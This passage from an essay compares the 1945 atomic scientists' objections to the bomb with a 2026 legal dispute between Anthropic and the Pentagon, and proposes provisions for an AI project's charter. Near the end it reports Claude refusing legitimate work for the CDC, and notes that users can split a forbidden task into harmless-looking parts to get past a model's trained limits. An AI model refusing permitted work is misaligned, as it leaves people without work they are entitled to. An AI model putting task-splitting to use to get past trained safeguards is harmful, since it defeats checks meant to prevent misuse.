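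She warned that a contractor whose terms the Secretary disliked would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had itself described the threats it had in mind.

The breadth of the ruling makes Henderson's warning somewhat more persuasive. National Law Review points out that a software company that can cut off customers for not paying, or send out updates, might now count as a supply chain risk. The same reasoning would apply to other AI developers, whose models also refuse some requests because of their training. The law still requires the Secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available, but the majority deferred heavily to him on both points.

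### The disagreement about motive

Katsas reconciled the two rulings by pointing to the different wording of the laws, and accepted that the California court could reasonably find no bad motive on Anthropic's part. This explains why the courts differed on what counts as a supply chain risk, but not why they differed on free speech, where the judges were applying the same Constitution to largely the same events.

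The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for advocating more regulation of AI. The Department had tolerated years of such advocacy and had kept pursuing a deal after Amodei published an essay calling for limits.

The timing fits both explanations. Lin stressed that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement, but it also came on the day of the contract deadline, which Hegseth had set two days before that statement. On 24 February, he had threatened a penalty for refusing the terms. The stronger evidence of retaliation comes from the government itself, because Michael's memorandum listed public criticism among the reasons for the designation. The government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever its contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would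 not have spared the company. Anthropic's refusal of the clause seems to have started the conflict, and the public argument probably made the penalty harsher.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said he had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a supporting brief from 17 former officials, including Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence. They argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion first and found reasons afterwards,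 and that developers would hesitate to build safeguards if any safeguard could lead to a designation.

The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026). The full court had not ruled by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and each had its own facts.

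In the meantime, the two rulings left Anthropic excluded from military work. The California court issued a permanent injunction, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised contractors to keep treating the ban under the 2018 law as binding.

Michael defended the ban on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He said the company's terms barred "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, which are broader restrictions than the two limits in the California record. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said it did not use it for "war activities" or in its supply chain.

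### The employees' letter and the White House accord

Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. In California, 38 people from major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions could discourage "professional debate" among those who best understood how AI might cause a catastrophe.

"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter from AI employees, was about how fast companies develop the most advanced systems, whereas the dispute with the Pentagon was about what a customer could do with an existing system.

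On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit (2026).

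The accord came about two months after the letter, but the letter did not necessarily lead to it. The accord relied on companies to supervise themselves, so its effect on the pace of development would depend largely on their choices. Anthropic signed it four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit. By then, the government was accepting the company's safety promises while excluding its products from military work.

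### Comparison with 1945

The clearest difference from 1945 is that the dispute was public. Szilard's petition was secret, so officials could hold it back without the public knowing. Amodei published his refusal within two days of the ultimatum, and the government filed its reasons on a public court docket, where outsiders could check them and argue about them. The employees who wrote to the courts and signed "Pacing the Frontier" were also free to say what they objected to. Some secrecy remained, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

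Anthropic also owned Claude and could decline to sell it on the Department's terms, whereas the scientists of 1945 could withhold only their labour. Anthropic had much less power over copies it had already delivered, which it could not alter or switch off.

| | Project scientists, 1945 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owned the technology | The government | The company |
| Could they refuse to supply it? | Individuals could resign, but the bombs stayed | Yes, though delivered copies kept working |
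| Who could learn of the objection | A few officials and cleared colleagues | Anyone |
| What the state did in reply | Kept the petition from Truman, classified it and sought evidence against Szilard | Stopped buying, excluded the company from military work and threatened to compel supply |
| Review by a court | None | Two courts, with opposite results |

The government could also put more pressure on a company than on a petitioner, because a company can lose customers. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

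Anthropic also had the means to challenge the government in court. A judge in California suspended the measures challenged there 17 days after the company sued, but in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed the financial risk to one company against judicial interference with military supply "during an active military conflict". The exclusion did not ruin Anthropic, and CNBC put the company's value at almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November.

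## What the record suggests for an AI project's charter

The scientists of 1945 and Anthropic in 2026 both tried to limit a technology their government thought vital to national security. Their experience can help people write a charter for an AI project, but AI differs from the bomb in ways that change what a charter can do.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The similarities are mostly political. In both periods, some of the people building the technology warned about it early, while officials worried more about a rival getting ahead and refused most firmly when asked to give up an advantage. An opinion piece in Common Dreams opposing a "Manhattan Project" for AI calls the parallels striking and points to the atomic scientists' suppressed dissent.

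Ownership is the largest difference between the Manhattan Project and frontier AI projects. Mint calls them "polar opposites" because the government started and ran the bomb project. Private companies build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), so they can refuse to sell it to the government.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, list further differences. AI research is more open and international than bomb research was, and AI already has great economic value. Its dangers are harder to picture, and there may be no equivalent of Hiroshima to demonstrate them before governments act.

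The number of uses matters even more to someone drafting a charter. An atomic attack was a single event on a particular date, so a rule could have required a decision beforehand. A model may handle thousands of requests a day from analysts, planners and programmers, and no single request obviously needs a president's approval. A charter for AI therefore has to define kinds of use, and somebody has to be able to see whether they occur. A developer can also train a model to decline some requests, whereas the bomb worked for whoever armed it.

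Some of these differences could disappear. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that in 2024 a US commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". If a government took over the leading projects and classified them, their staff would be in much the same position as the Met Lab's. A company's charter should specify what happens in that case, because the company could no longer refuse a sale.

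### Critics and defenders of the analogy

Several leaders of AI companies have compared AI with nuclear technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI both pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for governing AI, but it rejects non-proliferation as a framework. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

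Gibbons thinks comparing AI to nuclear weapons is misdirecting American policy, but she finds the comparison useful on one point. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that other people later use to harm millions. She thinks it is dangerous to leave either decision to one person. A charter should therefore restrain the developer's own leaders as well as its customers.

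Institutions that the atomic scientists founded still compare AI with nuclear technology. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) granted that the comparison offered some lessons for reducing AI risks, but stressed the differences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) drew lessons for AI from the nuclear age.

The fullest defence is Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI. Hatz accepts most of the differences that critics point out, but finds that authors often use the history in ways that don't depend on a close similarity between nuclear technology and AI. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for approaches that failed, and cite the bold proposals of 1944 to 1946 to show that governments can take radical ideas seriously. Finding out why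 a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

This defence is persuasive for the present question, because the way Groves handled a petition is some evidence of how officials behave when they want a weapon, whether it is a nuclear bomb or software. But Hatz only reviews how scholars use the analogy, which can't show that their advice is good.

### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the attempts at international control between 1944 and 1951, including the Baruch Plan. They conclude that radical proposals can win wide support, though that support may be brief or cynical. They also think technical experts who understand politics can shape policy a good deal. They advise experts to find political allies, which may do more good than a little extra research.

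The record shows how dismissive some government officials could be of the scientists. George Kennan met members of the scientists' movement in August 1946 and reported that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". After Oppenheimer told Truman in October 1945 that he felt he had blood on his hands, Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist".

Their findings on secrecy bear most directly on a charter. Groves's forecasts of a long American monopoly carried more weight than anyone else's because people assumed he had the most secret information. Bush, Conant and Szilard thought he was wrong, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing this effectively. Secrecy also misled the armed forces. In January 1946, military planners assumed that attacking 17 Soviet cities would require 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven.

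Zaidi and Dafoe probably overrate the experts' influence when they call the Scientific Panel instrumental in deciding how the United States would use the bomb. The Panel endorsed what the Interim Committee had recommended two weeks earlier. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this history is a single case, which one large shock could have changed, so they suggest learning more from how the people involved reacted at each stage than from the final outcome. The six provisions below follow that advice, but each still rests on only a few episodes.

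### Fix limits before the capability exists

By 1945 the government had spent two billion dollars on the bomb, and its leaders took for granted that they would use it. In 1942 the government could have agreed to a limit without giving up anything at the time. Hatz cites another reason to act early from Ord, who rejects plans to postpone AI safety work until powerful AI is close. Ord argues that leaks would keep rival teams near the leader, which would leave little time for the work.

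However, early limits may be the wrong ones. In 1942 most of the scientists wanted a bomb before Hitler had one, and few would have supported a rule that made it harder to use. Even Szilard still favoured using it in January 1944. An early limit is also easy to drop. Anthropic's two limits were in the military's terms from the start, but the company gave up most of its other restrictions when the Department pressed it in 2025.

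A charter could reduce the first problem by stating the project's purpose and requiring a new decision when that purpose ends. If the Met Lab's founding document had named the threat of a German bomb as the reason for the work, Germany's surrender would have obliged the government to give the lab's staff another reason, and they could then have decided whether to stay.

### Give objectors a power to withhold

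The AEC's advisory committee had a legal right to give advice in 1949, but Truman overruled it. Anthropic could refuse to sign a contract, which forced Hegseth to negotiate, threaten and finally explain himself in court. Because the company had something to withhold, it got a public argument, which none of the scientists' wartime appeals had achieved.

Britain's easy consent to the bomb's use under the Quebec Agreement is the best evidence against relying on a veto. A veto does little to restrain a government when the holder shares its aims, and when the holder doesn't, the government may try to take the veto away, as Hegseth threatened to do by compelling Anthropic to supply Claude.

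An independent board's power to delay a new use may last longer than a veto, because the government would give up less and elected leaders would still make the final decision. The board could, for example, hold back a new use for thirty days while the project's leaders answered its objections in writing. But officials would press for an exception in emergencies, and if they could declare an emergency themselves, the delay would do little to restrain them.

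### Provide a channel that superiors cannot block

Szilard's petition went through the officials it challenged, and they kept it from Truman. An AI project could let staff send an objection directly to its board and to a named official outside the chain of command. Staff could get a dated receipt and a deadline for a reply. The people receiving the objection should also have access to the technical evidence. Otherwise they may depend on one manager's estimate, as Byrnes depended on Groves's estimate of Russian uranium.

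Access to leaders often achieves little, as it did when Bohr met Churchill and Roosevelt, and when Oppenheimer met Truman and only annoyed him. A protected channel helps mainly when a leader doesn't know something that would change the decision. Truman may have been in that position in July 1945, when he described the bomb's targets as military. A project gives up very little by having such a channel, so it is worth including even if it rarely changes anything.

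### Seek a statute

A charter ranks below the law. If Congress had banned the two uses Anthropic opposed, Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause would have excluded them, no matter which company supplied the model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that Congress needs to act. Compact's *Big Tech's War on Democracy* quotes him as calling this a better long-term solution than an argument between a private company and the Pentagon. In *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) likewise think the dispute shows a need to renovate democratic structures, whichever company behaved better.

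A good statute is hard to get. Amodei admitted that Congress "doesn't move fast". Tech Policy Press' *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics* reports that a former Secretary of the Air Force recommended writing acceptable military uses into law, but that congressional proposals for limits have made little progress. It adds that regulation may not hold without real democratic accountability.

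One sentence in the Atomic Energy Act was enough to undo the civilian custody of the bomb that the law's supporters had wanted. A statute on military AI would need to name the forbidden uses and give the President no general power to waive them. Congress might instead require suppliers to accept every lawful use, which could leave a developer that asked for a law worse off.

### Protect dissenters

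After the war, government officials came to suspect even Szilard and Einstein. Zaidi and Dafoe report that in early 1948 the Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard under the Logan Act, which bars unauthorised people from negotiating with foreign governments. He had published an open "Letter to Stalin" calling for international control. The FBI later collected more than 1,500 pages on Einstein.

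A charter can forbid managers to dismiss or demote someone for a written objection. It can also guarantee that people who resign may tell their colleagues why, which the security officer at Los Alamos did not allow Rotblat to do. But it can't bind the government, which decides who has clearance for classified work. An employer's promise would not have saved Oppenheimer's clearance.

Officials also have a real security problem, because a trusted colleague can be a spy, as Klaus Fuchs was. No government will exempt scientists from investigation just because they have criticised a weapon. A narrower, more realistic law could say that advice given at the government's request is never evidence against a person's clearance. Under that rule, Oppenheimer's enemies could still have raised his lies of 1943, but Robb could not have used the committee's report on the hydrogen bomb against him.

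### Coordinate with rivals

One developer's refusal has little effect if another will do the work. Szilard found this when Joliot-Curie's group published its fission results, and Anthropic found it when OpenAI signed with the Pentagon. If developers shared a few limits, the government would find it harder to get around one developer's refusal by switching to another.

Such an agreement might be illegal, because competition law can treat a joint refusal to sell as a conspiracy against the customer. It would also leave out foreign developers, so officials could object that it helped their rivals. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that both the United States and the Soviet Union risked losing bargaining power by offering cooperation first. In a study cited by Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues use the Baruch Plan to warn that rivals will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. Chinese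 developers might see limits written by the leading American companies as unfair for the same reason.

Companies could avoid some of the legal risk by openly asking Congress for the same rule, or by each publishing its own limits. Their staff can also act without a joint agreement, as employees at OpenAI and Google did when they supported Anthropic in court.

### A worked example: a charter for the Met Lab

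Suppose the Met Lab had had a charter that barred the first use of the bomb until the President had given a recorded answer to any written staff objections to using it. The table shows what this would have changed.

| Event in 1945 | Effect of the rule | What officials could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June: Franck's committee leaves its report with Stimson's staff | The report counts as an objection eight weeks before Hiroshima | Stimson could have said that seven people did not speak for the staff |
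| 19 July: Szilard gives Compton the petition | Delay now holds up the attack, so Groves has a reason to forward the petition quickly | Groves could have stopped people from signing, as the Army did at Oak Ridge |
| 25 July: Stimson approves the strike order | The air force cannot act on the order until Truman answers | Stimson could have drafted a short refusal, or advised Truman to suspend the charter |
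| 6 August: The air force bombs Hiroshima | Truman has to reply before this date | Truman could have rejected the objection in one sentence |
| 9 August: The air force bombs Nagasaki | None, because the rule covers only first use | They would have needed to do nothing |

The rule would mainly have changed Groves's incentives. In July 1945 he could hold the petition for a week without delaying the attack. Under the rule, an unanswered petition would have stopped the attack, so he would have wanted Truman to reply as soon as possible. If he had sent the petition to Potsdam as quickly as he sent his report on the New Mexico test, Truman would have had about ten days to answer before the first bomb was ready.

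Truman was delighted with the test and would very probably have said no. Groves could also have argued that a rule for the Met Lab did not bind Los Alamos, which built the bombs, or the air force, which dropped them. Because the charter would have been the government's own document, Truman could have cancelled it without telling anyone outside the project.

The rule could still have mattered in smaller ways. Someone would have had to tell Truman in writing what the scientists expected the bomb to do, and he might have asked more about the targets. An answer to the Franck Report would have had to address its argument about Soviet trust, which the Scientific Panel barely discussed. The answer would also have shown whether Truman made a decision at all, which historians still dispute.

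A better version of the rule would cover the whole project and each attack separately. It would require officials to tell cleared staff when they planned to use the weapon, so that staff could object. It would also set a date for publishing the answer, because Groves's office kept even the petition secret after the war. With these changes, the United States would probably still have bombed Hiroshima, but the air force would have needed another answer from Truman before bombing Nagasaki.

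### Limits trained into the AI system

Developers can also put limits into the model itself. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic has disabled Claude from performing specific tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. The company also trains Claude on broader principles, which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says include "balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance". The two limits in the Pentagon dispute, by contrast, were in the contract.

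When Rotblat resigned, the work went on without him. The scientists of 1945 could not solve this problem, but a limit trained into a model does, because it stays when the person who wrote it leaves. It also works on classified networks where the developer can't see what users are doing, and it doesn't require any employee to risk a job or a clearance by refusing an order.

The state has at least three responses. It can exclude the product because of such limits, as the D.C. Circuit allowed. It can replace the product with a competitor's. Or it can obtain the model and retrain it, with or without the developer's help. Retraining takes skilled people, so it would again matter whether staff were willing to do the work.

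Limits trained into a model can also fail on their own. The model often lacks the context to tell a forbidden use from a permitted one, and users can split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. The model may also refuse legitimate work, as Claude did for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and commanders have good reason to worry about that.

A charter can partly address that worry by keeping the military limits trained into a model few, specific and public. The government could test those limits before accepting the model, so it would know what the model would refuse. The charter should also say who may change the limits and require a record of each change. But openness would not necessarily prevent an exclusion, because the D.C. Circuit majority did not treat concealment by the developer as a requirement for one.

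### Unelected developers and elected governments

Many critics object that such limits let private developers overrule a government. Hegseth said that the President and the American people should decide how the military behaves, not "unelected tech executives". Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* makes the argument more carefully. It accepts that Anthropic may legally set terms for its services. But it argues that when the company puts policy conditions in defence contracts, leaders whom the public didn't elect and can't remove decide for almost 350 million people what their military may do with a critical technology.

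This is a serious objection, and trained limits make it stronger. A president can argue with a contractor over a clause, but may not learn about a trained refusal until a model stops working. The developer's values could also be bad. A company that can train a model to refuse surveillance could train it to favour the company's own interests, and the public would have no vote on either.

The best reply is that refusing to supply something is different from overruling the buyer. Anthropic did not claim a right to stop the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons with another company's model. Even Thayer, who supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* argues that company limits are essential while the law has no meaningful checks on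 these uses. The podcaster Rob Wiblin also rejects the charge that Anthropic's refusal was anti-democratic.

Protect Democracy's argument supports a temporary limit better than a permanent one. Once Congress has considered a use and clearly allowed it, a developer can no longer justify its limit as filling a gap in the law. The developer may still refuse to take part, as any supplier may, but it should tell the government before the government depends on its product.

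The reply also works only while the government can use another supplier. If one company had the only model good enough for an important military task, its refusal would come close to a veto. So would a limit shared by all the leading developers, which is what coordination with rivals is meant to achieve. A limit that the government can easily avoid can be defended as a private choice, but it restrains very little. The more a limit constrains the government, the more it needs approval from elected legislators who can also change it.
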